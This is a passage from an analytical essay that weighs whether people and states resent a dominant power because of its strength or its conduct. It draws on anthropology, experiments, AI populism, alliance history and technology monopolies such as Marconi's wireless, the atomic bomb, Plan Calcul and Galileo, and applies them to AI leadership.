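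Image theory only partly supports the structural explanation, because superior power produces the imperialist image only when goals conflict. Some conflicts come from position, as when two countries want the same scarce chips, while others come from choices that a different government might not make. The table also has no image for a stronger country with compatible goals, the equivalent of the kindly master, so the theory gives little guidance about how people would regard one. Experimenters have tested parts of the theory by varying conditions such as relative power and whether goals conflict in invented scenarios.

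### How small societies restrain would-be rulers

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thought that people actively resist being dominated, and did so long before there were states. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), he collected accounts of 48 small societies, including hunter-gatherer bands and farming tribes, whose members kept their leaders in check. They began with criticism and ridicule. If a leader persisted, they ignored his orders, removed him, moved away from him or, in extreme cases, killed him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the followers jointly dominated anyone who tried to dominate them.

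Most of the men punished in these accounts had been bossy, stingy or violent, so their neighbours may have been reacting to their conduct. Richard Lee's *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969) describes a custom that is better evidence for the structural explanation. The !Kung people of southern Africa insulted the meat that a successful hunter brought home, however good it was. One man explained to Lee that a young hunter who killed a lot of meat would come to think of himself as a chief, so they belittled his catch to keep him gentle. They were responding to what success might do to the hunter, since he had done nothing wrong.

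Boehm's sample can't show how common this behaviour is, because he used societies for which he could find reports of it, and anthropologists had not looked for it equally carefully everywhere. Many other societies have accepted chiefs and kings for centuries. The methods also work best among a few dozen people who know one another and can leave. A company's customers can ridicule its chief executive, but he may never hear them, and they may have nowhere else to go. Boehm's work does show that people in very different settings have seen a need to restrain a person's growing power before it becomes too strong to resist.

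### Powerful people whom others accept

Other researchers think people resent only certain kinds of power. In *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished between dominance, which is influence gained by making others afraid, and prestige, which is influence gained when others freely defer to someone whose skills they want to learn. Dominance in this sense is narrower than Pettit's domination. People tend to stay close to prestigious people and avoid intimidating ones. Prestigious people also have a reason to be generous, because their followers can leave.

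Joey Cheng, Jessica Tracy and colleagues tested this distinction in *Two Ways to the Top* (2013). They put 191 students into small groups of strangers and asked each group to agree on which equipment would matter most for survival on the moon. Students whom others found intimidating gained about as much influence as students whom others respected for their skill, but the groups liked the respected students much better. The difference in liking therefore depended on how the students had gained their influence.

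People also respond to motives, even when power and outcomes stay the same. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher had one player propose how to split 10 points with another, who could accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. The proposer had at most two splits to choose from. When the proposer kept 8 points and offered 2, 44% of responders rejected the offer if the alternative had been an equal split, but only 9% did if the alternative had been for the proposer to keep all 10. When the proposer had no choice, 18% still rejected the offer, so some people objected to the inequality even when nobody was to blame.

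Fair procedures can make people accept authorities that are far more powerful than they are. Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), and 804 of them again a year later. Their opinion of the police and courts depended more on whether they thought the procedure was fair than on whether they got the result they wanted. They cared whether officials listened to them, stayed neutral and seemed to mean well.

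This is good evidence that conduct matters, but it does not rule out the structural explanation. Chicago's police and courts had to follow rules, and residents could appeal or vote for different officials. Most of the students could also ignore one another after the experiment. Prestige depends on this freedom to leave. A company might attract users with the best model and then keep them because all their work depends on it. Even if its managers remained as skilful and generous as before, the users' free deference would have become dependence.

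### AI populism

American politics now has a version of this argument about AI. In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), Jasmine Sun defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as both a technology and "an elite political project to be resisted." AI populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on people who do not want it. To them, it hardly matters whether they personally find ChatGPT useful, and the AI Now Institute takes the same view.

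Sun, a journalist who covers the AI industry, based her account partly on two trips to Washington in early 2026. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi, an interviewer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that she had sought out trade unionists, environmentalists, social conservatives and supporters of states' rights. They all worried that a few wealthy people were taking control at everyone else's expense. They were much less interested in the technical features that worry AI safety researchers.

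Sun thinks people protest against data centres because they have few other ways to influence AI. She contrasts this with factory automation in the twentieth century, when unions could negotiate over new machines and tie wages to higher output. Most office workers have no union to do this for them. Pettit similarly thinks unions are essential because they let workers deal with a powerful employer without fear.

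Sun's account also includes the other explanations. For the harm explanation, she cites the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that people resist technology when it threatens their incomes. She also says that opponents regard Sam Altman, and to a lesser extent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as two-faced. But many people she speaks to don't distinguish between the two companies and call both Big Tech. If this is typical, differences in character between individual companies can't explain much of the resentment, although the reputation of the whole industry still could. Sun's interviews can't establish how typical it is, and opinion polls are better suited to measuring that.

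Critics reply that this populism is not specific to AI. Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* (2026) quotes the technology critic Brian Merchant, who thinks "AI populism" is just populism. On this view, people see AI as the latest addition to an economy that was already unfair to them. Precariat Musings blames the elites of English-speaking countries, who since about 1980 have gained from weaker unions, rising house prices and globalisation while others bore the costs, and argues that this experience is why people don't believe promises to share the benefits of AI. Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026) traces the conflict to a centuries-old struggle between bosses and workers.

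Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, examined provisional survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries and found that optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of whether people thought AI was good for humanity. Confidence in institutions mattered only in some of the 11 groups they formed based on people's other values. These results suggest that distrust of elites is not the main cause of backlash everywhere, since if it were, opinions of AI should depend heavily on trust in institutions. The study has not been peer reviewed, and its question was about AI itself, so people who said AI was good for humanity could still resent the companies that own it.

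China is a difficult case for both sides. Precariat Musings argues that the Chinese are optimistic about AI because their leaders have raised living standards since 1979 and earned their trust. Sun spent two weeks there and found more resignation than trust. Her relatives could hardly imagine protesting, because the government supports AI and would crush any resistance. Yet her aunt, who works for a state-owned company, felt safer because the company had promised not to replace its workers with AI. Favourable opinion in China could therefore reflect trust, fear or real protection from harm.

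AI may also turn new groups against the powerful. The political scientist Jason Anastasopoulos told Gultasli, in *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, that AI threatens highly skilled work, whereas earlier machines mostly threatened manual labour. This could make anti-elite politics attractive to people who once expected to join the elite. Nautilus reported that in May 2026, graduates at the University of Central Florida jeered a speaker who called AI the next industrial revolution, which gives this idea some support.

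Distrust of elites does not automatically turn people against AI companies. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that these companies and populist politicians both dislike institutions that restrain them. A populist leader could therefore side with the companies and direct public anger at regulators.

### Whether the companies' own warnings feed the fear

AI companies have also given the public reasons to be afraid. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, compare the reaction to a moral panic, in which the public becomes much more alarmed than the harm justifies. Politicians and newspapers usually start such panics about a marginal group, but the alarm about AI comes largely from the heads of the companies that build it. They argue that these warnings work as marketing, because a product that could destroy civilisation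 must be very powerful. They also think the warnings distract people from present harms such as pollution and strain on the electricity grid. They support these claims with examples and reasoning but do not measure how the warnings affect public opinion.

Sun has a less cynical explanation. For years, the companies were mainly talking to investors and to researchers they wanted to hire, many of whom cared about safety. The public later heard the same statements. Senator Bernie Sanders made a popular video largely out of clips of AI executives describing the dangers of AI. Sun accepts that the executives may have been honest, though she suspects that some exaggerated their concern about safety to recruit researchers.

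Some of her reporting also counts against the marketing theory. According to The Present Age's *A Seat on the Rocket Ship*, her industry sources were gloomier about jobs in private than on the record. If their gloom were only a sales technique, they should have been more cheerful in private. But those conversations were about jobs, and executives who warn of human extinction might have different motives.

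Even an honest warning can cause resentment. An executive who says that his product may take people's jobs, and that he will build it anyway, is telling them that he has power over their future and they have no say in his decision. He is in a similar position to Parliament when it repealed the Stamp Act but declared that it could tax the colonists again. People could resent the expected harm, his willingness to risk it, or their inability to stop him.

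Silence is unlikely to solve the problem now. Sun told Qureshi that the recordings still exist, so an executive who changes his message seems to be flip-flopping. She thinks visible medical advances would help but doubts they would be enough for people whose mistrust comes from inequality. Those people would also need a clear share of the money.

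## The record of alliances against leading powers

No surveys record which countries people resented in 1700, but researchers can count the treaties their governments signed. If states resist power itself, they should have formed coalitions against the strongest country in each period, whatever its aims.

### Land powers and sea powers

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compares coalitions among the great powers over the last five centuries, treating Europe and the wider world as separate systems. It looks at the concentration of military power on land in Europe and at sea power in the wider world. Sea power usually belonged to the leading trading country: the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and more recently the United States. The paper examines how often coalitions formed against the leader, how large they were, and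 how often states allied with the leader instead.

The great powers frequently allied against a dominant state in Europe, but did so much less often in the global system. When sea power was more concentrated, opposing coalitions were fewer and smaller. Alliances with the leading sea power were larger and more frequent than alliances against it.

Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, reported that even on land, great powers had systematically opposed only leading states that came close to dominating Europe, not those with a smaller advantage. This finding fits the structural explanation if resistance begins only above some threshold of power, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that each increase in power brings more resistance.

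Levy and Thompson's explanation is that land powers are more threatening because their armies can cross a border, seize territory and depose a government. Sea powers have smaller armies and mostly want markets. Other countries may resent a sea power's terms of trade, but they fear invasion much more. They may also want its help against a dangerous neighbour, or a share of the trade it protects.

*Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), a post on the conservative blog American Power, took the article to mean that coalitions rarely form against a state that is both very strong and benign. The evidence doesn't establish that being benign matters as much as this reading implies. Britain was less able to invade the European powers than France was, and also less interested in doing so, and a count of coalitions can't show which of these differences reassured them.

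The European and global results also overlap. When Austria allied with Britain against Napoleon, it opposed the leading land power and sided with the leading sea power in the same treaty. Some of Britain's popularity as an ally may therefore have come from fear of France. The coalitions are also not independent of one another. Historians usually count seven against France between 1792 and 1815, but these were part of one long conflict, Britain helped to pay for most of them, and several governments joined repeatedly. They are therefore much weaker evidence than seven coalitions in unrelated conflicts would be.

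The small number of coalitions at sea may have other causes. *Sea Power*, a study that tests a formal model on more than two dozen navies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, attributes the concentration of naval power to high fixed costs. A country that cannot afford a fleet may dislike the leading navy but have nothing to contribute against it. Counting alliances also misses countries that respond alone, as Germany did when it began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Janzekovic points out in a 2024 thesis that early modern Europeans measured sea power and applied the idea of a balance to it. They evidently worried about naval dominance, even if they seldom formed a coalition to stop it.

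### Which kind of power AI resembles

American leadership in AI has a lot in common with sea power. The United States is far from most of its customers, it sells them something useful, and few of them could afford to match it. Levy and Thompson note that leading sea powers became leading air and space powers in the twentieth century, so AI could extend the same kind of dominance. If so, other countries would likely complain about prices and access but rarely form coalitions, and many would side with Washington. Levy and Thompson thought sea powers threatened one another most, so the United States and China would likely worry about each other more than other countries worry about either.

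But sea powers could also coerce other states. During its war with France, Britain stopped neutral merchant ships and searched them for goods that might help the enemy. In 1800 Russia, Sweden, Denmark and Prussia formed an armed league to protect their shipping. According to CIMSEC, a maritime security website, they agreed to escort convoys with several ships of the line (the largest warships of the time) and to keep 10 to 15 more in the North Sea. The British attacked Copenhagen in 1801, and the league soon collapsed.

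The members had mixed motives. Sweden wanted to take Norway from Denmark, its ally in the league. Prussia had little sea trade and joined reluctantly, under pressure from Russia and France. Still, the league formed against the leading sea power because of its interference with other countries' trade.

American restrictions on chips and models are closer to those searches than to ordinary commerce. Washington did not need an army to enforce its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. But losing access to a model is much less serious than losing a province, and Levy and Thompson's argument depends on that difference. The difference would shrink if a country came to rely on foreign AI to run its armed forces or electricity grid.

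For China's neighbours, Chinese AI is more comparable to land power than to sea power, because China also has a large army on their borders. Land power would also be the better comparison for any country whose AI could disarm its rivals, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear superintelligence might. Distance would then offer little protection, so the European coalitions would be more relevant than the naval record.

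### State systems outside modern Europe

Most balance-of-power theory draws on European history, in which no state managed to conquer all the others for long. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) therefore carried out eight case studies of different state systems, covering more than 2,000 years. They found no general tendency towards balance. One state often came to dominate, even when others saw the danger and tried to prevent it.

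In ancient China, several states repeatedly allied against Qin. Qin broke up the alliances with bribes and threats, and in 221 BC it conquered the last of its main rivals.

Wohlforth and colleagues thought coalitions often failed because each member wanted the others to bear the burden. Suppose that stopping a leader is worth 20 units to each of five countries and requires 50 units in total. If all five share the burden equally, each contributes 10 and gains 10 overall. But a country that stays out while the other four contribute the full 50 gains 20. If enough countries stay out for this reason, nobody stops the leader, and all five end up worse off than if they had all contributed.

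Governments were also often unsure which state would become the greatest threat, and by the time they knew, it could be too late. Copying the leader's methods might have helped, but the reforms could threaten the privileges of a country's own ruling class. A conqueror that could govern and tax its new territory became stronger with each victory. Dominance was less likely when the leader was bad at absorbing its conquests, or when new states from outside joined the system.

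Free-riding and uncertainty could affect responses to leading AI powers in the same way. A middle power might fear depending on American models but leave its neighbours to pay for an alternative. Leading developers may also have an equivalent to the advantage of absorbing conquests, if revenue from today's customers pays for the computing power that trains the next model.

*The balance of power in world history*, the companion book edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, includes a chapter on Greece around 200 BC. Macedon was threatening several smaller states, and two of them, Rhodes and Pergamon, asked Rome for help. This made sense under balance-of-threat theory because Macedon was close and Rome was far away. Rome defeated Macedon and within a few decades dominated the whole region, including the states that had asked for its help. A government that relies on American AI to offset China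 is taking a similar risk, though a much smaller one as long as American companies and officials can do no more than withhold technology.

Another chapter of the book describes the stability of East Asia between 1300 and 1900, when China was usually the strongest state. China mostly expected its neighbours to acknowledge its superiority and left them to govern themselves. But when the Ming dynasty annexed Vietnam in 1407, the Vietnamese rebelled, and they drove its army out twenty years later. Vietnamese rulers then resumed sending tribute. China was much stronger than Vietnam throughout, so China's conduct seems to explain Vietnam's changing response better than China's power does. But annexation also removed the last limits on what Chinese officials could do to the Vietnamese, so a structural explanation would also predict resistance.

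These systems had less contact with one another than the European coalitions did, so their evidence is more independent. But the records are poorer, and the winners' successors often wrote them. Much of what historians know about Qin's rivals comes from scholars of the Han empire, which inherited most of Qin's territory.

In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon reviewed four books on the balance of power and thought that at most a weak form of balance-of-power theory could survive. He explained in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, published in Duck of Minerva, that the weak form keeps Waltz's account of the pressures on states but drops his prediction that power will end up balanced. This means that a country's dominance in AI could last a long time even if others resented it from the start.

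### Whether states balanced against the United States after 1991

No military alliance had formed against the United States by 2003, but France, Germany and Russia opposed its invasion of Iraq that year. In 2005, the journal *International Security* published four articles with conflicting views on whether this opposition was a new form of balancing.

Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, argued that major powers were engaged in soft balancing, using international institutions, economic policy and diplomacy to delay and frustrate American plans without challenging American forces directly. He warned that this could become the basis for military balancing if the Bush administration continued its aggressive policies, and he advised the United States to give up the systematic use of preventive war. His warning assumes that other states were reacting to American conduct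 as well as American power, and could live with that power if Washington used it differently.

Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, explained that China, France, Russia, Germany and India had little reason to form alliances or build up arms against the United States because they did not fear it would end their independence. Some of them instead formed temporary coalitions and bargained at the United Nations over the wars in Kosovo and Iraq.

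Paul also counted Britain and Japan among the countries with enough actual or potential strength to help build a coalition. But Britain joined the invasion of Iraq and Japan supported it. All seven countries faced the same American power and the same American policy, so neither the power nor the policy can explain on its own why they reacted differently.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, thought Pape and Paul were mistaking ordinary politics for balancing. They proposed a strict definition, under which an action counts as soft balancing only if a state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. The action must also be meant to make the state safer from American power. They listed four other reasons why a government might obstruct Washington:

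- it may want to make money
- it may be dealing with a security problem in its own region
- it may disagree with a particular American policy
- its leaders may gain votes by opposing the United States.

Because politicians have many reasons to talk about checking American power, Brooks and Wohlforth gave little weight to speeches. They asked whether a policy would shift power or constrain the United States more, and whether the government would give up something else it valued to pursue it.

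Russia's arms sales to China and India shifted military power away from the United States, which made these partnerships look like the strongest case of countries allying against it. But Russia badly needed the money. Its arms industry was collapsing, and by 2000 only 20% of its operational weapons were modern. It also sold India more advanced weapons than it sold China, partly because many Russian analysts saw India as a hedge against China. No joint undertaking by Russia and China had seriously damaged either country's relations with the United States.

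The two countries had also set up the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which excluded the United States and often called for a multipolar world. Its main practical concerns were borders and terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, it supported the American-led campaign against terrorism, even though this brought American forces into the region.

Brooks and Wohlforth found no evidence of soft balancing in these partnerships, Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme, European defence cooperation or the opposition to the Iraq war. They also pointed out that America's allies had been difficult during the Cold War. In the decade after 1962, France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of American gold to undermine the Bretton Woods system, and the main European allies refused to help in Vietnam. Few people at the time thought those countries were becoming America's rivals.

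Lieber and Alexander (2005), in *Waiting for Balancing*, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argued that American strategy threatened only a few governments and terrorist groups, while most countries either shared its aims or had no direct stake, so only its targets would be expected to balance against the United States. Their argument fits the character explanation better than the structural one because it depends on what the United States was trying to do.

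The main difficulty with Brooks and Wohlforth's test is that power and policy are hard to separate, even in principle. France would not have needed a diplomatic campaign if Belgium had planned to invade Iraq, because Belgium could not have done it. The dispute therefore depended on American power, even if France objected only to the war. Brooks and Wohlforth could reply that every disagreement with a strong country would then count as balancing, which would make the term useless. They are probably right about balancing in the strict sense. But requiring a government to make sacrifices is a poor test of resentment, because the governments that depend most on the United States are the least able to make them.

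By Brooks and Wohlforth's standards, few AI projects would qualify either. Economic interest could explain Japan's Noetra. By hedging, Kazakhstan avoided choosing a side, much as Russia and China had avoided choosing between each other and Washington. Brooks and Wohlforth also cite the political scientist John Mearsheimer's argument that America's allies were becoming more independent because they feared it would withdraw its protection. A country could likewise build its own AI because it fears losing American technology, rather than because it wants to limit American power.

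Scholars have continued to use the concept of soft balancing since the Iraq war. Paul (2025) suggests that it may supplement military balancing the way non-binding international agreements supplement binding law.

*Soft Balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long, 2015) describes how Latin American states responded to frequent American interventions between 1898 and 1936 by trying to establish an international norm against them. These states were too weak to balance militarily. This remedy suggests that they objected to what the United States was doing, since a ban on intervention would leave it just as strong. But they also wanted a rule that would bind every president, rather than relying on a friendlier one, and people who resented unchecked power would want the same.

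### Votes at the United Nations

Governments can also show disagreement with a leading power by voting against it. The political scientist Erik Voeten, writing for Good Authority, calculated how often countries in each region voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly. Agreement had fallen since the early 1960s, apart from a rise in the early and mid-1990s. By the time he wrote, countries outside Europe agreed with the United States less often, on average, than the Soviet Union had during the Cold War. The main exceptions were former communist countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, which moved closer to the United States after 1991.

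The timing does not fit the structural explanation well. Agreement fell for decades while the Soviet Union offset American power, then rose just after the Soviet collapse left the United States without an equal. But the collapse also ended many Cold War disputes and freed Moscow's former allies to vote as they liked.

The average may also change even if no country changes its position. Dozens of newly independent states joined the Assembly in the 1960s, and many had different priorities from the United States. The average also depends on which resolutions come to a vote. If the Assembly votes every year on several subjects that isolate the United States, such as its embargo on Cuba, agreement will look low even if most governments cooperate with the United States on everything else. Voeten himself attributed part of the decline to the way the Assembly works. *At the United Nations, the United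 States May Not Be as Isolated* (Coggins and Morse, 2024) also questions whether the United States has little support there.

Alliances probably understate resentment because they are risky to join. Votes in the UN General Assembly may overstate it, since most resolutions are not binding and a government can vote against Washington with few consequences, perhaps to please voters at home.

Comparing consecutive presidents would help separate the effects of American power from those of American conduct, because power changes little around an inauguration. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, has used Assembly votes to study how states responded to Donald Trump's first administration. It describes his second as more interested in deals and public success than earlier unilateralist administrations, which had guiding principles or an ideology. If agreement with the United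 States fell under one president and recovered under the next, conduct would be the likelier cause. A steady decline under presidents of both parties would suggest a more lasting cause, such as American power or the Assembly's agenda. The long decline Voeten found looks more like the second pattern, although regional averages could hide sharp reactions by individual countries.

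## Histories of technologies controlled by one country or company

Treaties and votes reflect many disputes, while the history of a single technology is narrower and easier to date. Historians can often establish when a country or company gained control of the technology, when it first refused someone access, and when others began to build their own. If people resist power itself, resistance should begin before the holder has done anything wrong, so if it begins only afterwards, the holder's conduct is more likely to be the cause.

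The dates also help test a more specific idea, the access-denial hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, allies can tolerate a friend's monopoly as long as they can use the technology, and they turn to self-reliance when the friend refuses them access. If so, a leading country could keep its lead without much resistance by sharing access generously.

### Marconi's wireless company

At the start of the twentieth century, Guglielmo Marconi's British company led the new business of wireless telegraphy, which sent Morse code between ships and the shore. Its practical range was 30 to 40 miles, according to *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (Waterbury, 1903). A ship therefore needed a nearby station that would answer it, and Marconi had stations in Britain, Canada and the United States.

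Those stations refused to exchange messages with ships that carried a rival's equipment, except in emergencies. Lloyd's, the London shipping insurers, had agreed to apply the same rule at their own stations. The company argued that its rivals were infringing its patents and had no right to use stations it had built at great expense. It also declined to enter trials in Austria and the United States that would have compared its equipment with other makers'.

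In 1902 a Marconi station refused a message from a German liner carrying Prince Henry, the Kaiser's brother, home from America. Accounts differ about which station. Waterbury, a banker who became an American delegate to the conference that followed, says the Kaiser responded by inviting other powers to discuss the matter.

Nine countries met in Berlin in August 1903 to discuss wireless telegraphy. According to the minutes in ITU's *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903), the German chairman said his government's first aim was to prevent one system from gaining a monopoly. Germany, Austria, Hungary, France, Russia, Spain and the United States supported the final protocol (printed in Howeth, *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, 1963).

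Italy and Britain did not join them. Italy had a fourteen-year contract with Marconi. One of its delegates proposed that everyone temporarily adopt whichever system was best, saying he had no fixed preference, but he also praised Marconi's transatlantic experiments. The British delegate said his government had no legal power to impose such a rule at sea, and suggested that rivals should at least pay extra to use Marconi's stations.

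The countries did not vote by alliance. France and Russia were allied against Germany but voted with it. Waterbury points out that every European government at the conference had a monopoly of electrical communication in its own country, so they objected to depending on someone else's monopoly rather than to monopoly as such.

A second Berlin conference in 1906 produced a treaty whose third article required coastal and ship stations to exchange messages whatever equipment they used (Tower, 1906, *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*). Italian delegates had argued in 1903 that different systems could not work together reliably, but the American delegation replied that the US Navy was using eight of them. Britain could not accept the article in full without breaking its contracts with Marconi, so the conference let governments exempt particular coastal stations if they provided others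 open to everyone.

The Americans also wanted the rule to cover messages between ships, which their delegates had thought inadvisable in 1903. A British delegate promised to fight them "tooth and nail", but the conference approved the extension almost unanimously. It put the extension in a separate agreement so that Britain and Italy could still sign the main treaty, which took effect in July 1908. At the next conference, in 1912, nobody objected to compulsory exchange, and the company announced that it had stopped refusing to exchange messages.

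Some of the response to Marconi came before the refusals. According to *100 Years of Wireless Telephony in Germany*, the German professor Adolf Slaby watched Marconi's experiments and then rebuilt the apparatus in Berlin, where he demonstrated it to the Kaiser in 1897. The German armed forces began their own trials in 1899. Copying a promising invention is ordinary competition, and the organised resistance came after the refusals. In 1903, with the Kaiser's encouragement, two German firms combined their wireless businesses to form Telefunken. According to *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (Tworek, 2016), government contracts supplied 70 to 80% of Telefunken's revenue in its early years.

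The treaty was only part of the reason the monopoly ended. *The beginnings of radio communication in Germany, 1897-1918* attributes Telefunken's success against Marconi at sea to a new transmitter it developed between 1905 and 1908. The two companies then ended their dispute. Marconi told the *United States Senate Inquiry* into the sinking of the Titanic that his company and the Germans jointly ran the wireless service on German merchant ships and divided the profits.

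Open access did not satisfy American officials. In 1919 the US Navy and others in government pressed Marconi to sell its American subsidiary, which General Electric bought and turned into the Radio Corporation of America. Officials were unwilling to leave their country's radio links under British control, even though the company had stopped refusing messages in 1912 and Britain had just been an ally in the First World War. This fits the structural explanation better than anything in the Berlin conferences does.

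### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. Britain and Canada had helped develop the American bomb.

The United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly, but on terms that would have preserved it for some time. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further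 because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Baruch's plan resembled the strategic restraint that Ikenberry recommends, and it had the problem that Ikenberry's critics describe. Soviet leaders would have had to accept foreign inspectors and give up their own programme while trusting the United States to keep its promise at the last stage. Even afterwards, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb.

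The terms of the plan cannot explain why Stalin wanted a bomb, because he had approved a Soviet atomic project by early 1943, when the Soviet Union and the United States were allies. He gave it the highest priority in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima. His government learned about the American work from spies, because Washington had kept it secret from Moscow while sharing much of it with London. Stalin could have seen that as an insult, but he would probably have copied such a powerful new weapon anyway.

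Britain had a clearer grievance. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 that the two countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. Few members of Congress knew about this agreement when they passed the McMahon Act in 1946, which prohibited sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in 1952.

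That order of events favours the access-denial hypothesis, but British ministers had already approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, eight months before the Act. They were unsure whether the United States would defend Britain, and most assumed that a great power needed the bomb. At a meeting in October 1946, two ministers objected to the cost of a uranium enrichment plant. According to an official who was there, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, replied that he did not want any successor of his to be spoken to as the American secretary of state had just spoken to him, and that he wanted a bomb with a British flag on it.

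France started later, founding its atomic energy commission in October 1945. According to the Nuclear Museum, the commission's scientific founder, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, wanted it to pursue peaceful uses. *French Nuclear Weapons Program* (1964) dates the turn towards weapons to 1954 and attributes it to the discovery of large uranium deposits. France had a weapons research programme by 1956 and tested a bomb in the Sahara in 1960.

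The American monopoly on atomic bombs ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first, so France was not reacting to a monopoly when it sought its own bomb in the mid-1950s. But it had reasons to doubt its ally. The United States declined to save a besieged French army in Indochina in 1954, and in 1956 it forced France and Britain to abandon their invasion of Egypt. These disputes were about protection and foreign policy, and French leaders might have wanted their own bomb even if the United States had shared all its atomic secrets.

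Most American allies never built a nuclear bomb. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make one on its territory, but the promise was a condition of rearming and joining NATO, so it doesn't show that West Germany was content to go without. Italy, Japan and Norway also relied on American protection. In the early 1960s American intelligence analysts thought that eight countries besides France had the resources to build a nuclear force within a decade, but that only China had begun. They had missed Israel's secret program.

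Canada is the most useful comparison with Britain. It had also worked on the wartime project, and the McMahon Act excluded it too. In September 1945 it started the first nuclear reactor outside the United States, so it had much of the necessary knowledge, but Canadian governments decided against building a bomb. They had no great-power tradition to maintain and could assume that the United States would defend North America.

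### France's Plan Calcul

By the 1960s, American companies, above all IBM, dominated the world computer market. France could freely buy most of their machines, but not the most powerful ones, which scientists could use to design nuclear weapons.

*National Security Action Memorandum, NSAM 294, McGeorge Bundy to Secretary of State* (Bundy, 1964) instructed American departments not to help France develop nuclear forces. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Rusk considered whether to block the sale of two computers to France. He was wary of interfering in trade, but worried that the sales would make the United States look like a collaborator in the French weapons programme. Washington refused an export licence for an advanced computer in May 1965, according to *Séminaire supercalculateurs* (2013), a timeline from the French computing research institute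 Inria.

The French government launched Plan Calcul the following year. It set up a company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), to build French computers, and an office to direct the national effort. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, finds that the state had hoped to create an ordinary industry but ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer.

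The date at which French ministers began to worry complicates the common account that France decided to build its own computers because the United States, its ally, refused to license exports to it. General Electric, an American company, took control of France's leading computer maker, Machines Bull, in 1964, and the archives contain government papers on Bull from January of that year. The loss of a national company to a foreign buyer would have been alarming even if Washington had approved every licence.

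According to Inria's timeline, the plan had CII concentrate on medium-sized business computers, with only vague ideas for a very large one. The medium-sized machines could not replace the one that Washington had refused, so the weapons designers would gain little from them. The refusal probably made it easier to win political support for a programme that its advocates wanted for wider reasons.

The programme continued after access to American computers improved. In October 1966 the two governments agreed that the civilian side of the French atomic energy commission, but not its weapons division, could have advanced American computers. A year later the civilian side bought a CDC 6600, made by the American company Control Data, and in 1968 it bought a large IBM machine. The French government kept funding CII until the mid-1970s, when it merged the company with a firm controlled by the American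 manufacturer Honeywell.

French scientists cared less about self-reliance than their ministers did. *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions* describes how the atomic energy commission and the national research centre insisted on the most powerful computers available, whoever made them, while regional universities were content with less powerful French ones. The commission still preferred American machines when it could get them, even though it was the organisation that Washington had refused. IBM tried to present itself as a good corporate citizen of France, and it had supporters in the civil service and in business.

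The British and West German examples also weaken the case that refusal leads countries to pursue self-reliance. The British government supported the merger that created the computer company ICL in 1968, and West Germany began a programme of subsidies at about the same time. Neither country had suffered a refusal like the one in 1965. Both were worried about IBM's size and wanted a share of a growing industry.

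The American embargo did not stop France from building the bomb. In the mid-1970s the French weapons division wanted a more powerful Control Data computer, and according to a State Department memorandum, France ordered it after the Pentagon indicated there would be no problem. IBM complained because officials had repeatedly told it that such sales were forbidden. Kissinger recommended approval in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He thought a refusal might slow the French programme somewhat but would not prevent its progress, and would put France's growing military cooperation with the United States at risk.

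By then the United States had begun secretly helping France. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* says the French acknowledged that limited American help had saved them time and money on ballistic missiles, and they asked for more. Because France had built its own bomb, it could accept American technology without depending on it.

### Europe's Galileo

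The American armed forces run the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites let a receiver work out its location. They completed it in 1995, and anyone in the world can use its civilian signal for free. Until 2000, the United States deliberately limited that signal's accuracy to about 100 metres, while keeping a more accurate one for its own forces and some allies.

In February 1999 the European Commission proposed Galileo, a civilian European satellite navigation system. In May 2000 President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal, which made it about ten times more accurate. But he also said that the United States could now deny GPS to a particular region if its national security was threatened, which reminded European governments that Washington could withdraw the free service.

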